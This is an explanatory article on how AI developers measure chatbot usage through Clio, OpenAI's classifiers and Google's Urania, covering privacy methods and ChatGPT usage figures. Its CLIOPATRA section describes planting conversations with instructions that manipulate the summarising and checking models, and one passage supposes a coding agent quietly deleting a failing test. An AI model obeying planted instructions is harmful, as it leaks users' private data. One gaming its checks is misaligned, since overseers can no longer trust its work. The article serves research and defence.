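# What Usage Analytics Shows About the Requests AI Systems Receive, and Which High-Stakes Situations It Misses

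## What usage analytics measures and why the mix of requests matters

Usage analytics is the automated measurement of what people and programs ask an AI system to do. Software reads the conversations, labels or summarises each one, and counts the results, so no researcher has to read them. The developer then publishes only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish such figures.

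Usage analytics studies deployment traffic, meaning all the requests that released AI systems receive from users and from customers' software. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. The traffic mix is the share of traffic that each kind of request makes up, such as coding, homework or medical advice. Those shares depend heavily on which traffic an analyst looks at and what the analyst counts as one case.

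### Surfaces, access tiers and units of count

Every request reaches the model through a surface, which is the product or channel that carries it. A person might type a question about leeks into a chat app. A programmer might ask a coding agent, software that lets the model edit files and run commands on its own, sometimes for hours, to find out why a login page crashes. An insurer's server might send ten thousand claim letters overnight through an API, a connection that lets software call the model without anyone typing. The API is first-party if the insurer buys access directly from the model's developer rather than through another cloud company. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compares chat, its agent products Cowork and Claude Code, and the first-party API. It reports that most Claude usage was conversational a year earlier, but that sessions now increasingly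 consist of long tasks the model carries out as an agent.

Users are also divided by access tier, and a tier can span several surfaces. A tier is a class of account or permission (free, paid, organizational, restricted) that determines which models and abilities a user gets and, in practice, which study includes them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the data therefore "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organizations separately, with one sample of more than 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. If an accountant asks the same spreadsheet question from her personal account and then from her office account, the two requests belong to different datasets.

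The results can also change a lot depending on the unit counted, which may be a user, a message, a conversation, a tool call (a single action that the model takes through software, such as running code) or a token (a chunk of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word). Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Counting human messages therefore gives the first kind of post 13 times the weight of the second, while counting conversations gives them the same weight. Counting tokens makes the weights differ even more. Among work-related conversations, those about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many.

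In the consumer ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues drew their main sample by taking one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They drew two more samples from a smaller group of about 130,000 users, one in which heavy users count in proportion to the messages they send and one with at most six messages from any user. One co-author, writing in the newsletter Forklightning, calls classifying messages "an art rather than a science", partly because the full context behind a query is rarely visible.

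### Why software does the reading

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's analysis system and set out the reasons for building one. People put sensitive personal and business information into their chats, reading those chats all day is repetitive and can be distressing, and millions of messages arrive daily, too many for any team to read. The paper also notes that companies may hesitate to publish usage data because it can reveal their user base to competitors. Outsiders see only the figures that a company is willing to release.

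Surveys are another way to measure AI use, but people may not report their own use accurately. When Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed students, in work described on the University of Chicago's website, about 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Because the respondents are each other's peers, the two figures should roughly match. The researchers attribute the gap to shame, and students in a follow-up survey largely agreed. But KQED pointed out that students might also be overestimating their peers' use, or both underreporting their own and overestimating others'. The two percentages alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

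Even honest respondents can misreport how they use AI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) paired its survey with automated analysis of the respondents' conversations because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. People also presumably can't recall what fraction of their tokens went on debugging. Surveys are still better for learning what people think or hope about AI, which is why Anthropic now links one to its usage data.

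Public logs are the other alternative, and the best known is *WildChat* (2024). Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and datasets, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. They collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. Another log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a research demo in which visitors pick models from a list. According to *RAW* (2026), a paper on measuring refusals, the released data has no timestamps or user identifiers, so researchers can't use it to count by user or follow a trend.

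Such sites attract an unusual mix of users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat use and 5.1% of Copilot use, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Even WildChat's occasional users looked more like Copilot's heaviest users than its light ones. Later in the collection period, large numbers of prompts with identical templates arrived, evidently from software. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded all data from September 2024 onward to avoid most of these prompts.

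Copilot is also an imperfect baseline. Simple factual lookups made up about half or more of its use in that period, as one would expect from a chatbot attached to a search engine. The comparison therefore shows that WildChat is unusual, but not what a typical mix of requests would be. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) still describes WildChat as likely the best public dataset, and it has an advantage over company figures because anyone can inspect the data.

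*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a recent compromise in which a Stanford team wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them through Clio on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, and the team got back only group-level results. These outside researchers chose what to measure but not the traffic to measure it on, which covers consumer chat and leaves out Claude Code and Cowork.

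### The mix as a weighted sum

The overall share of any type of request is a weighted average across surfaces:

P(r) = Σₛ wₛ × p(r | s)

Here wₛ is the weight of surface *s*, which is its fraction of all traffic in the analyst's chosen unit. The weights add up to 1. p(r | s) is the share of request type *r* within that surface.

Suppose a company has just two products, with these invented figures:

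| | Chat app | Agent product |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 99% | 1% |
| Share of tokens | 80% | 20% |
| Coding, as a share of use within the product | 5% | 80% |

Coding is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 80% = 5.75% of use when weighted by users, and 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 80% = 20% when weighted by tokens. Both figures are correct, but the first describes what a typical user does with the company's models, while the second describes how the company's computing time is used.

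The example assumes that the within-product shares (5% and 80%) are the same in both units, but they usually differ. If a coding chat uses three times as many tokens as any other chat, then 5% of chats is 13.6% of chat tokens, and the token-weighted total rises from 20% to about 27%.

Missing data from one product can also leave a wide range of uncertainty about the overall mix. An analyst who measures the chat app perfectly, but knows only that the unseen agent product accounts for the other 20% of tokens, can say only that coding makes up between 4% of all tokens (if the agent product is never used for coding) and 24% (if it is used for nothing else).

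Movement of tasks between products can mislead in the same way. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reported that coding tasks were migrating from Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the first-party API. Someone with only the chat logs would mistake this for a decline in coding.

Taking the sum over groups of users instead of surfaces separates the effect of groups changing in size from the effect of people within them changing what they do. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew mainly because usage changed within each cohort of users. On Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals barely changed their habits, and the totals changed because new users had different habits.

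### Three uses of the mix

Economic measurement is the most visible use. OpenAI presents its Signals data as a resource for researchers and policymakers who want to understand AI's effect on the economy, and Anthropic matches conversations to the occupations whose tasks they resemble. The choice of weights matters because measuring how widely coding help has spread requires counting users, while measuring computing costs requires counting tokens. The choice of dates matters too. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each drew on a seven-day sample, and a sample from the week of the deadline would have overstated how common tax-related conversations usually are.

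Developers also use the mix to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's announcement of the system, reports that in September 2024 staff found a network of automated accounts generating spam to manipulate search rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, and staff could see the pattern only after software had grouped similar conversations from many accounts. After launching a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic also checked the clusters for harms that its pre-release tests had missed. Misuse investigations follow different rules from published research. Staff may have to review individual accounts, the data includes some first-party API traffic, and only authorized staff can see the results. The published mix is therefore narrower than the one the company's investigators use.

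The remaining use is to estimate how often a model meets the situations that its training was meant to prepare it for. Suppose developers want a model to have a certain disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way when a certain kind of situation arises. When the model is doing a company's paperwork and comes across falsified safety records, it should stop and raise the matter with the person in charge. The developers write several hundred examples of this, train the model on them, and release it. Does the disposition hold up outside the authored examples? Real traffic can confirm it only if somebody actually gives the model falsified safety records, *and* the analysis recognises that this is what happened. The expected number of usable cases is

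conversations examined × prevalence × chance of recognition

where prevalence is the share of conversations in which the situation occurs. With a million conversations, a prevalence of one in 200,000 and a 40% chance of recognition, the developers can expect two cases. If such records turn up only in an agent product that the sample leaves out, they can expect none, however the model behaves.

The high-stakes cases that usage analytics recognises will tend to be the ones where the model's training worked. If a model notices the falsified records and objects, the transcript will contain a lot of discussion of falsified records. But if it fails to notice, or notices and carries on, the transcript will look like ordinary paperwork, and software that labels conversations by topic will probably label it that way.

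Traffic is still useful to people who train models. Tamkin and colleagues argue that monitoring after release complements testing before it, because tests can only look for problems that somebody thought of. Traffic also includes situations that no test writer anticipated. It is less useful for studying situations that test writers did anticipate but that hardly ever come up in actual use.

### What "high-stakes" can mean

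A situation is high-stakes if an error or a bad choice could cause serious or irreversible harm. People use the term for at least three different things, and a count of one doesn't reliably show how common the others are.

A situation can be serious for the user, such as when someone asks whether to stop taking a heart medicine before an operation. It can be serious for third parties or society, such as when someone asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, or when a well-intentioned engineer asks for a maintenance schedule for a dam. It can also reveal the model's disposition. For example, a coding agent that can't get a program to pass its test might quietly delete the test. Even if the program is a hobby project and no harm follows, the choice matters because the same tendency could do real damage where more depends on the result.

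Existing scales mix these meanings. Shao and colleagues score each task on whether its effects are reversible, who will see the result (only the user, an internal team, or outsiders) and how large the impact would be, then combine the scores into one tier. That suits their study of what work people are willing to hand over. But a contract that outsiders will read scores higher on visibility than a private decision about medicine, and in their results legal and financial guidance ranks highest while personal health and lifestyle guidance ranks near the bottom. The health category presumably also includes many harmless questions, which would lower its average on any scale. The scale also doesn't capture the deleted test, because it rates what the user's task puts at risk, and a hobby project puts very little at risk, whatever the agent does to it.

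## How private conversations become published counts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google turn conversations into published figures in different ways. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and then names the groups. OpenAI sorts messages into categories its researchers wrote in advance. Google's Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results.

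An invented conversation illustrates the differences. Ruth Penhale, a porter at a small hospital in Cornwall, tells a chatbot that her father Colin, who is 71 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, has started taking ibuprofen for his knee. She asks whether this is dangerous. (It can be, because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding.) In her next message, she asks for help writing a text asking her brother to check on Colin without frightening him.

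### Clio: groups first, names later

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 and still uses it, now under the name Anthropic Insights. Clio first extracts facets, the attributes of a conversation that an analyst wants to study. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of messages. For the others, a model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user is asking for. The model is instructed to leave out personal details. For Ruth's conversation, the answer might be that the user wants to know whether two medicines are safe together and how to tell a relative. If the model follows its instruction, the answer omits Ruth's name, the hospital and Colin's age.

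Another model then turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings into k groups. It places k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands. Clio groups the answers rather than the conversations themselves, so which conversations are grouped together depends on the analyst's question. If the analyst asks about topic, Ruth's conversation will be near others about medicines, but if the analyst asks about prompting style, it might be near one about spreadsheets from somebody who also explains the background before asking anything.

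Clio then applies an aggregation threshold, discarding any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person could fill a group by asking the same thing 200 times. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and, for contrast, some from other groups, then writes a title and a short description, again instructed to leave out anything private. Finally, a model grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio drops those that fail. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include anything that identifies a village of 100 people or a business of 15, so a description that mentioned porters at one small Cornish hospital should fail even if it named nobody.

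Claude also arranges the groups into a hierarchy so that analysts can start with a few dozen broad headings and work down. The broad headings can hide large differences between requests. In one worked example on WildChat, Clio put a question about epistemology and one about using less computing power to train a language model into quite different groups, but two levels up, both came under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

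For misuse investigations, Anthropic's staff use a version of Clio without the aggregation threshold or the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that this version's results can lead back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

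### How far to trust Clio's groups

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages from a fixed hierarchy of topics, so they already knew each conversation's topic. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably easier to sort than real ones, because each was written to fit a category. Ruth's conversation is about both medicine and how to word a text message. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but Clio assigns each of them to a single group. The appendix also reports that in a manual check from the original research, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their group's description.

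Those accuracy figures are for topics only. Nobody validated questions that ask Claude to judge how the model behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic warns researchers not to cite the figures in support of such results. If a researcher asks what the assistant did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. The instructions for naming groups also tell Claude to prefer titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance can end up under the heading "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises against using these names to estimate how common a harm is.

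Badly worded questions are also hard to detect when nobody can read the conversations. In 2026, Anthropic ran three studies through Clio for outside groups: the Stanford team, a group at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Clio's answers with the transcripts. But Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because people use the two services differently. Anthropic's staff removed all results from one Oxford question because they strongly suspected its wording had caused misleading descriptions.

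Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and measured how much private information remained after each step. They found none in the final groups. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but nobody in the test was trying to make Clio reveal private information.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's researchers choose the categories before any software processes a message. In the method Chatterji and colleagues describe, a tool called Privacy Filter first removes personal details from the sampled message. A small model, gpt-5-mini, then reads the message with up to ten earlier ones for context and picks a label from a list. Without the earlier messages, the model couldn't tell that "10 more" is a request for more things to do with teenagers. The researchers see only the labels.

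Each message gets several labels. One records whether it seems to be for work, and another whether the user is asking for information, wants something done, or is just expressing a feeling or opinion. A third puts the message in one of 24 topic categories, which the researchers combine into seven broad topics. A fourth matches it to one of 332 work activities from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. A fifth is a guess at whether the user was satisfied, which OpenAI made with the larger GPT-5.

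If OpenAI samples Ruth's first message, it will probably count as "asking", as unrelated to work, and as "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care". If it samples her second, that will probably count as "doing" and as "Personal Writing or Communication", because the model's instructions are to go by the last message when a conversation covers several things. The published total then includes one more piece of personal writing but doesn't show that the text was about a dangerous combination of drugs.

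OpenAI's Signals data use the same labels but a different sample. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals samples messages uniformly, whereas the original study took one message from each sampled conversation. Long conversations therefore count for more in Signals, and some of the published shares differ.

To check the labels, Chatterji and colleagues had people label messages from WildChat and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

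κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two labellers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two labellers agree on 90% of messages, but would agree on 80% by chance because nearly all the messages are of one kind. Then κ is only 0.5. For the labels that three people checked, on 149 messages, the results were:

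| Label | Between pairs of people | Between the model and the people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Seven broad topics | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| User satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model scores higher than the people on the first three rows partly because of how the comparison was made. The most common answer among three people is steadier than any one person's answer, so almost any competent labeller would agree with it more often than two individuals agree with each other. The people also saw only a one-sentence summary of the earlier messages, while the model saw the messages themselves.

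The model's errors in labelling topics are also systematic. It used "Practical Guidance" more often than the human labellers did, and "Seeking Information", "Technical Help" and "Self-Expression" less often. Classifying a million more messages would reduce the random error in the share OpenAI reports for each topic, but not this bias.

Even human labellers often disagreed on the 332 work activities. Chatterji and colleagues report a κ of 0.37 between their two labellers in one place and 0.27 in another. They disagreed partly because the activities can overlap. In the paper's example, one person might label a request for a short story as developing artistic content, and another might label it as writing material for artistic or commercial purposes. A count of either activity therefore depends a good deal on who does the labelling.

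To compare occupations, OpenAI needed to know users' jobs without its researchers seeing any individual's record. An outside vendor assembled publicly available employment and education data for a sample of about 130,000 users and held it in a data clean room, a system that lets two parties run agreed calculations on their combined records without either seeing the other's. A committee of six co-authors and then the data partner had to approve each analysis. The system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, so it would report 99 anaesthesiologists only as part of a broader group, such as medical professionals.

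The 100-user minimum removed a lot from these comparisons, though it did not apply to every count of messages. Chatterji and colleagues ranked seven common work activities for each occupation, but only one, getting information, had enough users among construction workers to appear. The minimum excluded farm workers and building cleaners from the ranking entirely.

### What clusters find and what fixed categories find

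Fixed categories are better for measuring change. OpenAI can count health questions in July 2024 and again in December 2025 using the same definition. Clio's open-ended groups don't allow this, because two runs on the same data will divide it differently. One run may split a topic into three groups while another keeps it in one. Anthropic therefore recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, and clusters for finding out what each category contains. Its system now tallies the multiple-choice answers and clusters the open-ended ones.

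Clusters are better at showing variety that a fixed list hides. OpenAI's instructions include "How to do my eyebrows" as an example for the health category, so Ruth's question about bleeding and a question about eyebrows count toward the same total. Clio would probably separate them, as long as enough other people had asked about drug combinations.

Clusters can also expose a fixed classifier's mistakes. Anthropic uses safety classifiers to flag conversations that may break its rules, and Tamkin and colleagues compared those flags with Claude's rating, from 1 to 5, of how concerning each conversation was. Averaged by cluster, the two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for résumé help, apparently because résumés are full of personal information. The classifiers had also flagged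 the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Researchers using a fixed list would have found the Dungeons & Dragons problem only if they had already suspected it.

Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's score as the correct answer in this comparison. They had found the score reliable in separate tests, but some apparent classifier errors may be errors in the score.

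### Attempts to break the privacy protections

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions and on groups being large enough. Even with a minimum group size, readers can sometimes find a hidden figure by subtracting the published ones from the total. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. If the system hides the remaining category for being too small, a reader can still work out that one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it helps somebody learn about an identifiable person or organization.

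*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often identifying details are copied from conversations into the descriptions of groups of conversations. The test used 3,000 artificial conversations, about 60% of which contained planted strings such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers. Software grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each description quoted just a few conversations.

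Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, a phone number or a ZIP code. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. This result gives the defence only limited support. The deletion rules covered strings that resembled the planted ones, which made them more likely to work, and Mehta applied both measures at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment is better evidence against quoting users in published summaries, a method Clio doesn't use. Mehta tested a purpose-built pipeline rather than a company's product, so there was no developer to reply.

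In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed artificial medical conversations with real ones from WildChat and tried to learn the diagnosis in one target's conversation. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and can add conversations to the data. The added conversations are similar enough to the target's to be put in the same group, and they contain instructions meant to manipulate the models that write and check the group's description. If Colin had been the one chatting, an attacker who knew that he was a 71-year-old man who bruised easily might have learned about the heart condition he takes warfarin for.

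The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and its confident answers were nearly always right. In a larger pool of 100,000 conversations, it was just as precise but worked on fewer targets. Checks by a privacy-auditing model missed major leaks.

These experiments always included the target's conversation in the data, but in a real study it would have to be drawn in a random sample. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 400, an attacker has at most a 1 in 400 chance of exposing any particular one, whatever conversations they plant. So the 65% figure greatly overstates the danger to a given user. But the attack does undermine the main argument for Clio's design, which is that several imperfect protections are unlikely to fail together, because the same planted conversations got past all of them.

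When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic commented on the attack's feasibility, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring defences, including better filtering and restricted access. In August 2026 it published the results of the outside research groups' studies, along with an audit by privacy researchers at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the option of more, and couldn't identify any user. However, they connected one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained phrases distinctive to that software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

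The audit doesn't settle the dispute, because the auditors worked from finished results and couldn't plant conversations. Anthropic has argued that planting would be difficult but hasn't tested this. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. Their conversations would then have to survive random sampling, form a tight enough group, and get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. Anthropic's analysis covers both people who plant conversations and malicious researchers, but Anthropic treats them as different people. Someone who was both would already know the question, but their conversations would still have to survive random sampling, which seems to me the stronger of Anthropic's defences.

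Kairouz also helped write Urania, the main alternative to Clio's approach, so he has a stake in the conclusion that only formal guarantees are enough.

### Urania: a mathematical limit on what one conversation can reveal

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, set out to produce Clio-style summaries with differential privacy, a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains Ruth's conversation and the other doesn't. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

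Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the conversation. A small ε means the two probabilities must be nearly equal. The δ is a small extra allowance, and setting it to zero gives the strictest version.

Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and there is a 20% chance that the published results mention blood thinners when Ruth's conversation is left out. Including it can raise that chance to at most 22.1%. A detail that could come only from her conversation has no chance of appearing when the conversation is left out, so it can't appear when the conversation is included either. If δ were above zero, the detail could appear with a probability of at most δ.

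Like Clio, Urania first uses a model to summarise each conversation, then creates an embedding of the summary. It finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private version of k-means, which adds randomness so that no single conversation has much effect on where a centre goes. Ruth's conversation joins the group with the nearest centre, but Urania never publishes which conversations belong to which group. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size falls below a threshold.

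For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of conversations and assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a prepared list of about 200. Ruth's might be "medication", "health" and "family". Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest results. Another model then writes the group's description from those keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary, so instructions planted in a conversation never reach it. An attacker who planted enough conversations could still distort what a group appeared to be about, but couldn't use them to extract Ruth's details beyond the limit set by ε and δ.

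If finding the centres uses ε₁, estimating the group sizes uses ε₂ and counting the keywords uses ε₃, the guarantee for the whole procedure is ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. Writing the descriptions adds nothing to this total, because any calculation that uses only protected results is protected too. If the keyword list comes from private conversations, building it needs its own protection.

The guarantee also applies per conversation rather than per person. If someone has 50 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results reveal about all of them together is weaker, with 50ε in place of ε. At an ε of 0.04, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.04, while 50 can change it by a factor of about 7.4.

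Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version to compare with Urania. They measured how far the two systems' summaries overlapped in phrases, topics and meaning, and had language models judge their quality. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, report that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones, and that Urania leaked little compared with the alternatives when tested on whether an attacker could tell if a given conversation was in the data. The preference is encouraging, but a summary made from common keywords can read well and still leave out what made a group distinctive.

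Tucker-Ray and other Google researchers applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. They used Urania to help develop a fixed list of purposes, had a model sort the conversations into five of them, and then used Urania to form about 800 clusters within those five categories. They also asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted something removed from a picture, and published the answers as percentages for each cluster. The aggregate statistics used a total ε of at most 0.04, and the researchers dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution.

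They say the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. That is too strong, since differential privacy limits how much a conversation can change the probabilities but doesn't eliminate every risk. Their choice of clusters also limited what they could discover. For recreational images, they kept only the clusters that matched trends they had already identified from the press, social media and blog posts, so a trend that nobody had written about would not appear.

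### What the guarantee costs in detail

The keyword list removes detail first. If "warfarin" isn't among the 200 or so keywords, Ruth's conversation can contribute nothing more specific than "medication". Clio could produce a group about blood thinners and painkillers if enough people asked about them, whereas Urania might describe the same group as health advice about medicines. A longer list would allow finer descriptions, but it would also make the count for each keyword smaller, and noise can most easily change the order of keywords with small counts.

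Added noise also makes the counts less accurate. A standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε when each conversation is counted once. With an ε of 0.1, that is about 14 conversations. If an analyst splits that ε equally among 20 questions, each gets 0.005, and the standard deviation rises to about 280. An error of 280 hardly matters in a group of 100,000, but it makes a count of 60 meaningless. Each additional question makes the other answers less precise unless the analyst accepts a weaker privacy guarantee.

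An empty group sometimes passes the size threshold because the noise added to its count happened to be large. Urania then gives the group random keywords, since leaving it blank would reveal that it was empty. The model writes a description from those keywords, so a reader may see a plausible summary of conversations that never took place. A higher threshold makes this rarer, but it also removes more real groups.

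Protecting a table of counts is simpler than protecting text. Tamkin and colleagues said they didn't use differential privacy for Clio because it produces rich written descriptions. OpenAI's Signals avoids that problem by using fixed categories, and OpenAI adds differentially private noise to the figures. But its methodology page gives no value for ε or δ, so people who use the data can't work out how strong the protection is or how much of a small monthly change could be noise.

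## What people ask consumer chatbots

The largest published studies of consumer chatbot use cover ChatGPT and Claude. In both studies, most requests serve a few ordinary purposes, such as writing, explanation and practical advice. The studies report different shares of use for work and especially for coding, partly because the services have different users and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic define their categories differently.

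### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2025

Chatterji and colleagues measured topics using a sample that runs from May 2024 to June 2025. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans grew nearly sixfold, from about 451 million to 2.6 billion, and the share unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but non-work messages rose eightfold.

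The classifier's instructions include "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. A student's essay presumably also counts as non-work, which matters when comparing these figures with Claude's.

Three of the seven broad topics, Practical Guidance, Writing and Seeking Information, accounted for about 77% of conversations. Practical Guidance stayed near 29% all year. Writing fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image tools. Technical Help fell from 12% to around 5%, but total traffic grew more than fivefold over the same period, so the number of Technical Help messages still roughly doubled.

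In Practical Guidance, unlike Seeking Information, the answer depends on who is asking. A runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, but if she asks for a training plan for her current fitness, she is seeking guidance. Many real messages must fall between the two. OpenAI's labeling model is biased towards Practical Guidance, so the 29% for that category is probably too high and the 5% for Technical Help too low. The combined share of guidance and information, a little over half, is likely to be more reliable than either part.

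Among the narrower categories, tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, general how-to advice for 8.5%, computer programming for 4.2%, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%.

Chatterji and colleagues also report that about two-thirds of Writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied. That figure is too high because it includes "Argument or Summary Generation", a category the classifier's instructions define as arguments and summaries on topics the user has *not* provided in detail. One of the examples is a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which is new text. Editing and translation alone still make up more than half of Writing messages, so most of these messages do involve existing text.

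When messages were sorted by what the user wanted, 49% were Asking (looking for information or advice), 40% were Doing (wanting a finished product, such as an email or code) and 11% were Expressing (neither). Among work messages, 56% were Doing and 35% were Asking. About 35% of all work messages were requests for ChatGPT to write or rework text. Across all messages, Asking was growing faster than Doing.

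About 58% of work messages fell into two broad groups of job activities from O*NET's list. One covers finding, recording and interpreting information, and the other covers making decisions, giving advice, solving problems and thinking creatively. Getting information and solving problems ranked among the top five activities in nearly every occupation. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT probably improves people's work mainly by supporting their decisions. This conclusion is in tension with their Doing figure, because more than half of work messages asked for a product rather than advice.

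### ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI (2026) launched Signals in February 2026 to turn these one-off measurements into a regular series. The 26 October 2026 update covers messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026.

The first version used 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI's accompanying guide gives the privacy values missing from the methodology page (ε is 2 and δ is 1/N, where N is the number of messages sent in the period). Readers can therefore calculate the noise for at least that version, and it typically shifts a count by no more than a couple of dozen messages. Ordinary sampling error is larger but still small, so a topic with a true share of 5% would usually come out between about 4.9% and 5.1%. Finer breakdowns, such as topics within a single US state, use far fewer messages and vary more.

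OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading topics in the second quarter of 2026. Multimedia, which OpenAI calls the fastest-growing use, had reached 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image model in April. That is only slightly above the 2025 study's figure of just over 7% for mid-2025. Either the share fell and then recovered, or the two series differ because Signals gives long conversations more weight. In September 2026, writing and technical help were more common in work messages than in other messages, as they had been in the earlier study.

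*From asking to doing* mainly compares work with leisure, though its title could suggest that people now ask fewer questions and hand over more tasks. People are more than twice as likely to be Doing when they use ChatGPT for work. In the 2025 study, the ratio was probably nearer 1.6. If 56% of work messages and 40% of all messages were Doing, and work accounted for 27% of the total, then about 34% of non-work messages were Doing. This estimate is rough because the 40% covers more than a year and the 56% describes the end of it, but it suggests that the gap between work and leisure has widened.

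Whether Doing has grown as a share of all messages also depends on what share of messages are for work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and non-work use continued "in line with past trends". The work share had been falling, so the phrase could mean that it kept falling or that nothing unusual happened.

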